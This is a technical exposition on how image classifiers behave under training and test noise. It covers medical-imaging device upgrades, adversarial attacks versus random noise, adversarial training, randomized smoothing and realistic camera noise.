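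### How a network learns from images that are mostly noise

Noise that is independent from image to image largely cancels out when a network can combine thousands of images. Suppose a pixel has an average value of 0.8 in one class of digits and 0.2 in another. If random greys with an average of 0.5 replace 75% of the pixels, the two averages become

$$0.25 \times 0.8 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.575 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.25 \times 0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.425$$

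The difference shrinks from 0.6 to 0.15. No single image shows it reliably, but it is easy to detect in the averages. MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class, so the standard error of an average pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.0065.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues show that a very wide network ends up using these averages. Let p be the share of pixels replaced, d the number of pixels, N the number of training images and C the number of classes, all equally common. The derivation rescales the images and the noise so that both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It measures the similarity of two images by their overlap, which is the product of their values at each pixel, averaged over all pixels. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

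1. If training minimizes the squared error, the output of an infinitely wide network for a new image is a weighted sum of the training labels. The weights depend on the overlaps between the new image and the training images, and on the overlaps among the training images.
2. A pixel contributes to the average overlap of two training images only if it is intact in both. The average is therefore (1 − p)² times the overlap of the clean originals. At p = 0.95, this factor is 0.0025, so all the training images look about equally unlike one another.
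3. A clean test image has all its pixels intact, so its average overlap with a noisy training image is 1 − p times the clean overlap. This factor is 0.05 at p = 0.95, which is small but 20 times larger than 0.0025. Most of the usable information about the class comes from these overlaps.
4. No training image stands out from the rest, so all of them get equal weight. The output for a class is the sum of the test image's overlaps with that class's training images, minus an amount that is the same for every class.
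5. Adding up these overlaps is equivalent to measuring the overlap with the average image of the class. Further layers change all the outputs by the same factor, so the ranking of the classes doesn't depend on depth.

The network therefore chooses the class i with the highest value of

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{x \cdot (m_i - m)}{d}$$

Here x is the test image as a list of pixel values, $m_i$ is the average clean training image of class i, and m is the average over all classes. The dot means multiplying the two values at each pixel and summing the products. The network never receives the clean training images, but a faint copy of their averages remains in the noisy data.

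The output also has a random part, because the noise doesn't cancel out completely. The useful part grows in proportion to (1 − p)N/C, while the standard deviation of the random part grows in proportion to $\sqrt{N/(Cd)}$. Squaring the useful part and dividing by the variance of the random part gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{SNR} \propto \frac{\left[(1-p)N/C\right]^2}{N/(Cd)} = (1-p)^2\, d\, \frac{N}{C}$$

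The formula compares conditions but doesn't give an accuracy. For example, raising the share of replaced pixels from 90% to 95% halves 1 − p and cuts the ratio to a quarter, so it takes four times as many training images per class to make up for it.

The researchers checked the formula in their experiment with 97% noise by varying the number of training images and the number of pixels, which they increased by enlarging the digits. On logarithmic scales, the signal-to-noise ratio rose with N × d at a slope of 1.03, against a predicted slope of 1. Enlarging a digit adds no detail, but each new pixel gets its own independent noise, so the network has more values to average over.

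The theory holds well only above about 90% noise, so it doesn't fully explain the results at 75%. All three datasets contain small, simple images that suit a comparison with class averages. Neither the theory nor the experiments show how a network trained on noisy street photographs would do on clean ones.

The derivation also assumes that the clean images and the noise have the same mean and variance, which matters for sensor upgrades. If they don't, the score can change sign in some networks, which would then choose the class the image resembles least. But a mismatch in brightness isn't always harmful. In the main experiments, which used ordinary pixel values, accuracy was high even though the clean test images were much darker than the training images, because clean digits are mostly black and the random greys average 0.5.

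### How a better sensor can lower accuracy

Some sensor faults shift every reading by the same amount. Suppose two equally common classes have true readings of 0 and 1, and the old sensor adds an offset of 1. The training readings are 1 and 2, so the network learns a threshold of 1.5 and classifies every case correctly. A new sensor without the offset gives readings of 0 and 1, which are both below 1.5. The network then assigns every case to the lower class, and its accuracy falls to 50%.

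Reducing the new sensor's noise doesn't improve accuracy here. If both sensors also add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, accuracy is 97.7% on the old sensor and 51.1% on the new one. The 1.1 points above 50% come from noise pushing a few upper-class readings above 1.5. Reducing the new sensor's noise to 0.1 lowers accuracy back to 50%.

The whole drop in the noise-free case is mismatch loss, and lowering the threshold to 0.5 removes it. The owner could estimate the shift without labels by comparing the old sensor's average reading (1.5) with the new one's (0.5). This works only if the mix of classes stays the same. If the upper class has shrunk to 10% of cases, the new average is 0.1, and matching the averages would add 1.4 to each reading instead of the correct 1. Lower-class readings would then be 1.4, barely below the old threshold.

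Removing purely random noise can also do harm, even when overall accuracy rises. For example, an alarm might monitor a machine's vibration. Without sensor noise, the readings average 0 whether the machine is healthy or faulty, but their standard deviation is 0.1 when it is healthy and 1 when it is faulty. The old sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. If half the readings come from faulty machines, the most accurate alarm goes off when a reading is more than 1.18 from zero with the old sensor, or more than 0.22 from zero with a noise-free one.

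| | Old sensor, cut-off 1.18 | New sensor, cut-off 1.18 | New sensor, cut-off 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty readings that set off the alarm | 40% | 24% | 83% |
| Healthy readings that set off the alarm | 24% | 0% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 58.2% | 61.9% | 89.9% |

The upgrade raises accuracy by almost 4 points, but the alarm misses many more faults than before. The cut-off was set high because noise from the old sensor would otherwise have caused constant false alarms. That noise also pushed readings from some real faults over the cut-off, and with the new sensor those readings stay below it. Anyone who cares mainly about missed faults would be worse off until they lowered the cut-off.

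An owner who knows exactly how the old sensor distorted its readings can add the same distortion to the new sensor's readings, and the old network will then perform as it did before. This restores full accuracy in the offset example. In the vibration example, it would bring back the old detection rate of 40% along with the false alarms, so a new cut-off is much better.

### A retinal-scan system on two new scanners

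*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system for reading three-dimensional scans of the retina made with near-infrared light. A segmentation network labels each part of the scan as one of 15 classes, such as a type of tissue or an image fault. A classification network then uses these labels to suggest one of four referrals, from urgent to observation only. The segmentation network learned from 877 partly hand-labelled scans, and the classification network from 14,884 scans with known referral decisions.

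All of these scans came from one type of scanner. The researchers then tried the system on scanners from two other manufacturers, before and after retraining the segmentation network:

| Scanner | Wrong referrals before retraining | Wrong referrals after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.5% (55 of 997) | not applicable |
| Second | 46.6% (54 of 116) | 3.4% (4 of 116) |
| Third | 16.4% (10 of 61) | 9.8% (6 of 61) |

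The second scanner's images looked very different from the original ones, and the segmentation network labelled the unfamiliar structures as extra layers of the retina. The result after retraining shows that the images contained enough information, so about 43 of the 46.6 percentage points of error were mismatch loss. The paper doesn't rank the scanners by noise or quality, so this case shows the effect of changing devices in general, which may differ from the effect of improving a device in one respect.

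The repair needed 152 hand-labelled scans from the second scanner, which the researchers combined with the 877 original ones. The classification network still worked without changes because a correct tissue map looks much the same whichever scanner produced the image. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a single network to predict referrals directly from scans, and it had the same 5.5% error rate on the original scanner. Adapting that network to a new scanner would probably take many new scans with known referral decisions.

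For the third scanner, the researchers added only six hand-labelled scans. The error rate fell by 6.6 points, but that is a difference of four patients, which could be due to chance.

The problem could also be detected without knowing the correct referrals. The system contains five separately trained copies of the segmentation network, and their maps differed greatly on the second scanner. After retraining, the maps agreed on most structures. A hospital could monitor this disagreement after installing a new device, although the networks can also all make the same mistake.

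### A software upgrade in breast screening

A device can change without any new hardware. Breast-screening services use X-ray images called mammograms to decide which women to recall for further tests. A commercial AI tool gave each of about 56,000 women in a Scottish screening programme a score between 0 and 1, based on their past mammograms. At the threshold its maker had set in advance, the tool would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. The maker had not calibrated the tool on the model of X-ray machine used in the programme.

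A higher threshold reduced the recalls and revealed a second problem. Four of the machines had received software upgrades on different dates, and the tool's recall rate jumped on each machine at the time of its upgrade. The tool would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women each month before the upgrades, and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The tool had not changed, and the human readers' recall rate showed no such jump. Because the upgrade dates differed, a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation.

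The upgrade seems to have acted much like the offset in the earlier example, by moving scores relative to a fixed threshold. The tool still ranked the women well, since a woman with cancer scored higher than a woman without cancer in about 95% of possible pairs. Using separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade lowered the recall rate to 13.0%, but the tool then caught 91.4% of the cancers found in screening, compared with 98.3% at the original threshold.

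Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, write that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. They identify it as a software version that also raised the X-ray dose for breasts up to 50 millimetres thick. A higher dose reduces noise, so part of the harm may have come from an improvement in the images. This is uncertain, because the version number they give doesn't match the one recorded for the Scottish machines.

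Changes like this are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography machines in the UK and found seven models, each running between two and seven versions of the control software. Most of the Siemens machines used more than the standard dose, some 50% more. In one group of 26 machines from another manufacturer, up to six software versions were in use at the same time. The audit didn't measure how much these differences affect AI tools, but it shows that an AI tool can be used under a mixture of old and new conditions within one national programme. Hospitals also can't always reverse an upgrade that turns out badly.

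Mackenzie and colleagues suggest training AI tools on the detector's raw data, which changes less than the processed images that radiologists look at. Hospitals rarely store the raw data, so most would have to start doing so.

The problem has also appeared in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial of Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The system had done well on 115,973 past mammograms from five screening services, but the new cases differed enough that its threshold needed recalibrating.

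### When a new threshold is not enough

Adjusting a threshold works if the device change has moved the scores of both classes together, but it can't separate classes whose scores now overlap more. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this problem in a Swiss screening programme. The researchers ran a commercial AI tool, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. They first chose the threshold that worked best for all the machines together, then the best one for each machine.

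| Machine | Cancers flagged, shared threshold | Healthy women flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged, own threshold | Healthy women flagged, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 90.5% | 23.1% | 87.8% | 12.4% |
| GE | 90.5% | 22.4% | 90.5% | 16.9% |
| Philips | 65.7% | 4.6% | 77.1% | 8.0% |

Images from the Philips machine got much lower scores. The median score for cancers found in screening was 28, compared with about 75 on the other two machines. When the threshold for the Philips machine was lowered from 23 to 16, the tool caught more cancers but still missed almost a quarter of them.

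Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool was trained on too few images from this machine. An executive at the company that makes the tool said the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Human readers detected 94.3% of the cancers on the Philips images, which suggests the images contained enough information. But most of the cancers are in the data because those readers found them, so the comparison favours the readers.

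The Philips group also included only 35 cancers, and the new threshold caught four more of them. The researchers chose the thresholds and measured the results on the same mammograms, so the tool would probably do slightly worse on new ones. Each machine was used on different women, but the difference in scores persisted after adjustment for age, breast density and medical history. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using an AI tool on some machines if separate thresholds don't solve the problem.

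### Sharper CT detectors

Computed tomography (CT) builds a cross-section of the body from many X-ray measurements. Ordinary detectors turn X-rays into light and then measure the total signal, including some electronic noise. New photon-counting detectors register X-ray photons one at a time and ignore signals too weak to come from a photon, which removes much of the electronic noise. They also produce sharper images.

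Sharper images can change the measurements that doctors and AI tools make. In a blurry scan, a bright calcium deposit in an artery spreads into neighbouring pixels and can make the artery look narrower than it is. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (Qin, Moghadasi and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI tools that measure deposits in the heart's arteries, cites a comparison in which 49% of 49 patients moved to a less severe category with a sharper, photon-counting scanner. An AI tool trained on the older scans might have learned to correct for the blur, and the same correction could make it underestimate the disease on the new scans.

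A scanner upgrade could plausibly make an AI tool less accurate, but there is still little direct evidence of this. The reclassified patients show that the measurements changed, but not how often an AI tool made a mistake. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a detection tool checked on one scanner may miss more disease or raise more false alarms on another. It gives the same warning about software that uses a neural network to remove noise from scans, so an upgrade meant only to clean up the image can also cause these errors.

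A hospital can measure the effect directly by scanning some patients on both machines before it retires the old one. The disease is the same in both scans, so any change in the tool's answers beyond its normal variation between repeat scans comes from the device. One correct diagnosis per patient can label both scans. The hospital can then calculate the upgrade gain, check each type of error separately and start collecting examples for retraining.

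## Is an adversarial perturbation just another kind of test noise?

Ibias and colleagues put adversarial attacks in the A(clean, noisy) cell, which fits because the network learns from clean inputs and then receives altered ones. But an attacker chooses each change to make a particular network fail on a particular input, whereas random noise doesn't depend on the network. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that an ordinary network classified 94.8% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but none of them after an attack made changes that people hardly notice. Accuracy under random noise and under attack are mathematically related, but a network can do well on the first and very badly on the second.

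### Random signs and chosen signs

Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 input values by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. It predicts one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Each input value can change by at most ε.

If each of the 10,000 values goes up or down by ε at random, the changes mostly cancel out, and the total typically shifts by √10,000 × ε, or 100ε. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the signs so that every change pushes the total the same way, which shifts it by 10,000ε.

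If the total starts at 500ε, random changes have to shift it by five standard deviations to reverse the answer, which happens about three times in 10 million. An attacker can reverse it by changing each value by only slightly more than ε/20. With d input values, choosing the signs shifts the total √d times as far as random signs typically would, so the attacker's advantage is largest for big inputs such as photographs.

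An attacker can work out whether to raise or lower each pixel from the gradient of the neural network's loss, which measures how the loss changes as each pixel changes. A common attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps that raise the loss and trims the total change whenever it exceeds a size limit. The limit usually applies either to the largest change in any one value or to the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

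An attack also depends on the correct label, so it can push accuracy below the level of guessing. Suppose all the weights are +1 and each of the 10,000 values averages 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A single value identifies the class only 51% of the time, but the total does so 99.9% of the time. Random changes of 0.06 per value barely affect accuracy. If an attacker moves every value by 0.06 towards the wrong class, the two averages swap and accuracy falls to 0.1%.

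### How errors under noise imply errors nearby

A network's error rate under random noise can be used to estimate how close the nearest error is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a flat decision boundary, which is what a linear classifier has. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes an error at a rate μ below one half, the distance from the clean input to the nearest error is

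$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of Φ. For an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, the distance is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23.

An ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 input values. Adding noise with a σ of 0.1 to every value typically moves the photograph a distance of 0.1 × √150,528 = 38.8. The nearest error is about 0.23 from the photograph, about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy, yet the classifier is right on 99% of those copies.

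These facts are compatible because only the direction straight toward the boundary matters. The noise in that direction is a single random number with a standard deviation of 0.1, however many pixels the image has, and it exceeds 0.23 only once in 100 tries. Almost all of the remaining length runs parallel to the boundary, where it can't change the answer. An attacker points the whole change at the boundary. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the photograph, alters each value by about 0.0006, or 0.15 of a step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

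Making fewer errors under noise moves the boundary away very slowly:

| Error rate at σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |

Cutting the error rate under random noise from 1% to one in a million only doubles the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so a classifier can be almost perfect under random noise and still be easy to attack.

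Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove a similar relationship for boundaries that are flat or curve only slightly. To cause an error, a change in a random direction has to be about √d times as long as the smallest change that causes one. If an attacker can choose the best combination of m random directions, the factor is √(d/m), which falls from √d for random noise (m = 1) to 1 for a full attack (m = d). Most of this drop occurs while m is still small relative to d. With 1% of the directions, an attacker needs a change only 10 times as long as the smallest one.

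### Do real networks behave as if their boundaries were flat?

Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line the formula predicts.

The formula can roughly predict the distance to the nearest error of one wrong class even when an error of another class is much closer. In one example, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle when the noise had a σ of 0.08. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is 0.25 away, and PGD found one at 0.19. When the attack was allowed to produce any wrong class, it found an error at 0.024, where the network classified the image as an indri, a kind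 of lemur.

For inputs that are already noisy, the error rate limits how far away the nearest error can be, whatever the boundary's shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, where $\sigma$ is the noise's standard deviation, $\mu$ is the error rate under that noise, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No boundary with the same error rate keeps errors farther away than a flat one does. Ford and colleagues conclude that we should expect nearby errors from networks that make mistakes under noise.

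Adversarial errors can still look very different from ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial image task with a known boundary between the classes. With nearly unlimited training data, ordinary test errors were close to this boundary, on images that people also found hard. Adversarial attacks worked almost everywhere and often caused obvious mistakes. When attacks could only produce realistic images, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining adversarial errors were mostly on difficult images. These results suggest that many adversarial errors come from unrealistic inputs, for which ordinary training data give a network no guidance.

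Salvatore and colleagues started from images of pure noise and adjusted them until a network was more than 90% confident that they showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the images they produced for a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. If the region of images that the network classifies as cats extends in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to it.

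The pattern also held for the image–text model CLIP, where a meaningless string of letters produced a region with about as many dimensions as a real description did. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions resisted attacks better, but even in the most resistant networks, the number of dimensions was far from that for real photographs. These correlations don't prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust.

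### Adversarial training as matched training

If an attack is a kind of test noise, the matching remedy is to train on attacked inputs. Adversarial training does this. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, write the standard version as

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right]$$

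Here θ denotes the network's weights and ℓ the loss, and δ changes each input value by at most ε. For each batch of training examples, PGD searches for the changes that raise the loss most, and a training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples.

Unlike sensor noise, an adversarial perturbation changes as the network learns. Each new set of weights has different weak points, so the attack has to be recalculated throughout training. This makes adversarial training much slower, because every attack step requires another pass through the network.

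The earlier example, with a precise feature 1 and a noisy feature 2, shows what this does to a simple classifier. Suppose an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.6. The table compares the two earlier rules with the linear rule that is most accurate under this attack:

| Training | Weights | Clean inputs | Gaussian noise (σ = 1) | Attack (up to 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50 and 1 | about 100% | 69.7% | 18.4% |
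| Gaussian noise | 0.495 and 0.5 | 93.2% | 80.6% | 61.8% |
| Adversarial | 0 and 1 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 65.5% |

Each rule is the most accurate in the condition it was trained for. The class averages of feature 1 are only 0.5 from zero, so the attacker can always move them past zero. The adversarial rule therefore ignores this feature, which lowers its accuracy on clean inputs by 16 points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the same reason for the loss of clean accuracy in larger models. Many weak features can be very accurate together, as in the example with 10,000 values, but a robust classifier can't use those that an attacker can reverse.

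The noise-trained rule does nearly as well under attack as the adversarial one, because this example has only two features. With 150,528 inputs, independent noise still disturbs every direction, which satisfies the coverage condition that Rajput proved for linear models. But only a tiny share of the noise is in the direction an attacker would choose.

### What adversarial training does to accuracy

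RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Its top CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 93.68% of clean photographs, and 73.71% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its full range. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks this 2024 network first. The network's training included 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10.

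The ordinary network fell from about 95% to 0%, and this network recovers about 74 of those 95 points. By the earlier definitions, those 74 points are mismatch loss and the other 21 are information loss, though the second label doesn't really fit because people still recognise the attacked photographs. The information is still there, so better training might recover more of the lost accuracy.

Papers on adversarial training rarely state how much clean accuracy it costs. To measure this, Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 networks on RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design:

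| Test images | Attacker's limit | Average difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | −7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | total length of 0.5 | −3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | −17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | −8.5 points |

About half of these comparisons use an ordinary network of similar design, because nobody had published the clean accuracy of an exact match. Counting only exact matches shrinks the CIFAR-100 difference to 14.0 points and barely changes the others. The true loss of clean accuracy may be larger, since about a quarter of the CIFAR networks in the 8/255 tests trained on extra data that the ordinary networks may not have had. The most robust ImageNet network scores 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under attack. The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so these results don't cover later methods.

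Adversarial training often helps with random noise too. Ford and colleagues found that it raised a CIFAR-10 network's average accuracy on common corruptions by about as much as noise training did. Noise training helped more with noise but less with blur, and both methods lowered accuracy on fog and contrast. Under the most severe contrast change, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3%, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. Robustness to small attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to random noise, however. On handwritten digits, a well-known adversarially trained network resisted small attacks but did no better under random noise than an ordinary network.

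Rajput compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10 with a vision transformer. One network trained with a penalty that imitates training on noise, and the other with adversarial training:

| Training | Clean images | Gaussian noise (σ = 0.1) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-style penalty | 81.0% | 73.8% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial training | 64.7% | 62.2% | 44.6% |

Someone who tested only with random noise would choose the first network over the second, which is the better choice if attacks are expected. Both kinds of training helped a great deal with random noise, since an ordinary network scored 78.0% on clean images and 50.2% under noise.

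Random noise lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the other network's by 7.2, but the adversarially trained network was less accurate both with and without the noise.

### Turning accuracy under noise into a guarantee

A high score against known attacks doesn't rule out a stronger attack. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by using accuracy under random noise to prove that no small enough change can alter the answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), the method adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs a network on each copy and returns the most common answer. If the network gives that answer for a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above one half, the answer stays the same for every change shorter than

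$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph as a dog. The radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, so no change shorter than 0.64 can stop "dog" from winning the vote. If the share is 99%, the radius is 1.16. Including the runner-up's share in the calculation can give a larger radius. If p is the top class's share and q is the runner-up's, the radius is $R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\right)$.

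The proof for the first formula looks for the worst network that is consistent with the vote:

1. An attacker adds a change of length r, so the noisy copies now spread out around a different point.
2. Many different networks could give the answer "dog" for a share p of the original copies. The one that loses the most votes after the change has a flat boundary at right angles to it.
3. For that network, the share of "dog" votes after the change is $\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\right)$. With p = 90%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, it is 75%.
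4. The share stays above one half as long as r is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Any other network does at least as well.

This is the distance given by Ford and colleagues' formula for an error rate of 1 − p. For a single network with a flat boundary, the nearest error is exactly that far away. A more complicated boundary can have much closer errors, but the vote averages over them, so the guarantee applies to the vote and not to the network's answer on one image.

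The network has to be accurate on noisy images for this to work, so Cohen and colleagues trained it with the same level of Gaussian noise that the vote uses. On ImageNet, they got these results with the best noise level for each radius:

| Radius | Correct answer without attack | Correct answer with guarantee | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
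| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

More noise makes larger radii possible but hides more of the image, so accuracy on unattacked images falls. The radii are also small compared with RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value, which allows a change with a total length of up to 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table.

Nobody can run the network on every possible noisy copy, so the method estimates p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image, which took 110 seconds on one graphics processor and left at most a 0.1% chance that a stated radius was too large. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the sample can only support a radius a little under 4σ. A prediction without a guarantee needs far fewer copies and took 0.15 seconds with 100, but the method declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close.

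The guarantee covers only changes smaller than the radius, and a rotation or a patch of fog can easily change an image by more than that. The guaranteed answer can also be wrong if the network classifies most of the noisy copies of a dog as a wolf.

### Why binning looked robust to attacks

Ibias and colleagues found experimentally that, for some datasets, binning can absorb small random changes. Several early defences against adversarial attacks used the same idea, and they seemed to work because the usual attacks failed against them.

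Binning the input removes the gradient that those attacks follow. The network's input changes only at a cut between bins, so the gradient is zero between cuts and gives the attack no direction. Inputs that cause errors still exist, because an attacker can push values across the cuts.

Athalye and colleagues adapted the attacks to such defences. Broadly, they kept the real binning when calculating the network's answer but used a smooth approximation of it when calculating the gradient. This gradient was accurate enough for the attack to find inputs that the network misclassified. Without additional adversarial training, a binning defence for CIFAR-10 that had appeared robust had 0% accuracy under the adapted attack.

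Binning was one of many defences that relied on hiding the gradient. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven did this. Their adapted attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. Standard adversarial training was not among the seven, and its CIFAR-10 network still scored 47% under attack.

Random noise inside a network can also hide the gradient, because each run gives a different one. Averaging over many runs recovers a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as random guessing finding errors that a gradient attack missed. Other researchers began to treat a defence without these signs as proven, but *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the list misses some cases.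 Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but its guarantee doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds.

Testing with random noise is a simple extra check on a defence against adversarial attacks. Ford and colleagues ran several of the failed ImageNet defences on images with Gaussian noise, including one that reduced the number of brightness levels, a form of binning. None did better than an undefended network. A defence that moves errors further from the original images usually also makes fewer errors under noise. The check can wrongly fail a defence, as it would have with the adversarially trained digit network, or wrongly pass one, as it would have with Rajput's noise-style network, which had 16.6% accuracy under attack.

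Evaluators still need to adapt attacks to the defense they are testing. On RobustBench, a method called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under the standard attacks, higher than the first-place network. An attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its score to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks the method second.

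## What do these experiments show about reliability in use?

An experiment that trains and tests networks on both clean and noisy data can show that noise causes a loss of accuracy. If a network misclassifies more photographs when noise is added to them, and nothing else has changed, the noise is the reason. Comparing networks that differ only in their training noise shows the effect of that noise, provided there are enough networks to average out chance differences. But these results hold for one type of network, one dataset and one kind of artificial noise.

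Reliability also depends on how often each condition occurs. In the hypothetical example from the first section, the clean-trained network scored 95% on clean inputs and 60% on noisy ones, and the noise-trained network scored 90% and 80%. If a share q of a camera's images are noisy, their overall accuracies in percent are 95 − 35q and 90 − 10q, which are equal when q is 0.2. The clean-trained network is therefore more accurate if 10% of the images are noisy (91.5% against 89%), but less accurate if 30% are (84.5% against 87%). The value of q has to come from field records, because the experiment measures only the four accuracies.

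### How sensor noise differs from simulated noise

Most experiments add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel. In a real camera, the strength depends on brightness. Light arrives as separate photons whose number varies at random, and this variation grows with the amount of light. The electronics add further noise even in complete darkness. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, model the variance of the noise as

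$$\sigma^2 = a\mu + b$$

Here μ is the pixel's average brightness, and a and b depend on the sensor and its light-sensitivity setting (ISO). If a is 0.01 and b is 0.0001, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.022 in a dark area (μ = 0.04) and 0.091 in a bright one (μ = 0.81). Cameras later brighten the shadows with a curve close to a square root, which stretches the dark values and compresses the bright ones. The standard deviations then become about 0.056 and 0.050, so the dark area ends up slightly noisier. Using a single σ for the whole picture doesn't reproduce either pattern.

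Camera software also mixes neighbouring pixels when it fills in colours, smooths the picture and compresses the file, so the noise in one pixel resembles the noise in the next. Averaging nine pixels cuts independent noise to a third, but it doesn't reduce noise that all nine have in common. A network that learned to average out independent noise may therefore have little protection against the noise in real photos.

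Bhatt and Kaiser found smoothing even in an iPhone's raw files, which should contain nearly unprocessed sensor readings. Photographs of a plain board came out smooth, while those of textured scenes at the same settings were visibly noisy. The usual method of measuring noise on a plain surface would therefore underestimate it. The manufacturer's noise profile had a similar fault, because it levelled off at high ISO settings, where noise should keep growing.

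The researchers ran a denoising network on real and simulated noise in the same scenes. With noise simulated from the manufacturer's profile, the denoised pictures were 5.3 decibels better than with real noise, a squared error about 3.4 times smaller. With noise simulated from the researchers' own calibration, the gap was 1.9 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5. Both kinds of simulated noise were easier to remove than the real noise, so testing this denoiser on either would have overestimated its performance. For a professional Sony camera, the existing profile was nearly as good as their calibration. They did not test classifiers, which could react differently.

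Several recent papers try to generate more realistic noise. *Dark Noise Diffusion* (2025) trains a network to generate the part of the noise that doesn't depend on brightness, which it identifies as especially hard to model. *RAW-Adapter* (2025) takes a simpler approach and adds sensor noise and other faults to raw camera data, whereas most benchmarks corrupt the finished picture.

### Experiments with recorded noise and real cameras

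One way to check simulated noise is to train a network on it and then test the network on recorded noise. *Learning from Noise* (Kowalczyk, Jeziorek and Kryjak, 2025) studied event cameras, in which each pixel reports only changes in brightness. Noise in these cameras consists of false reports, which the researchers simulated by making every pixel produce them at random, at the same average rate. They trained some networks at one fixed rate and others at a rate chosen at random for each example.

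On recordings of 101 kinds of object, a network trained without added noise fell from 67% accuracy at almost no noise to 35% at five false reports per pixel per second. The same type of network trained with noise at random rates averaged 69.5% over the whole range, and its accuracy hardly changed with the noise.

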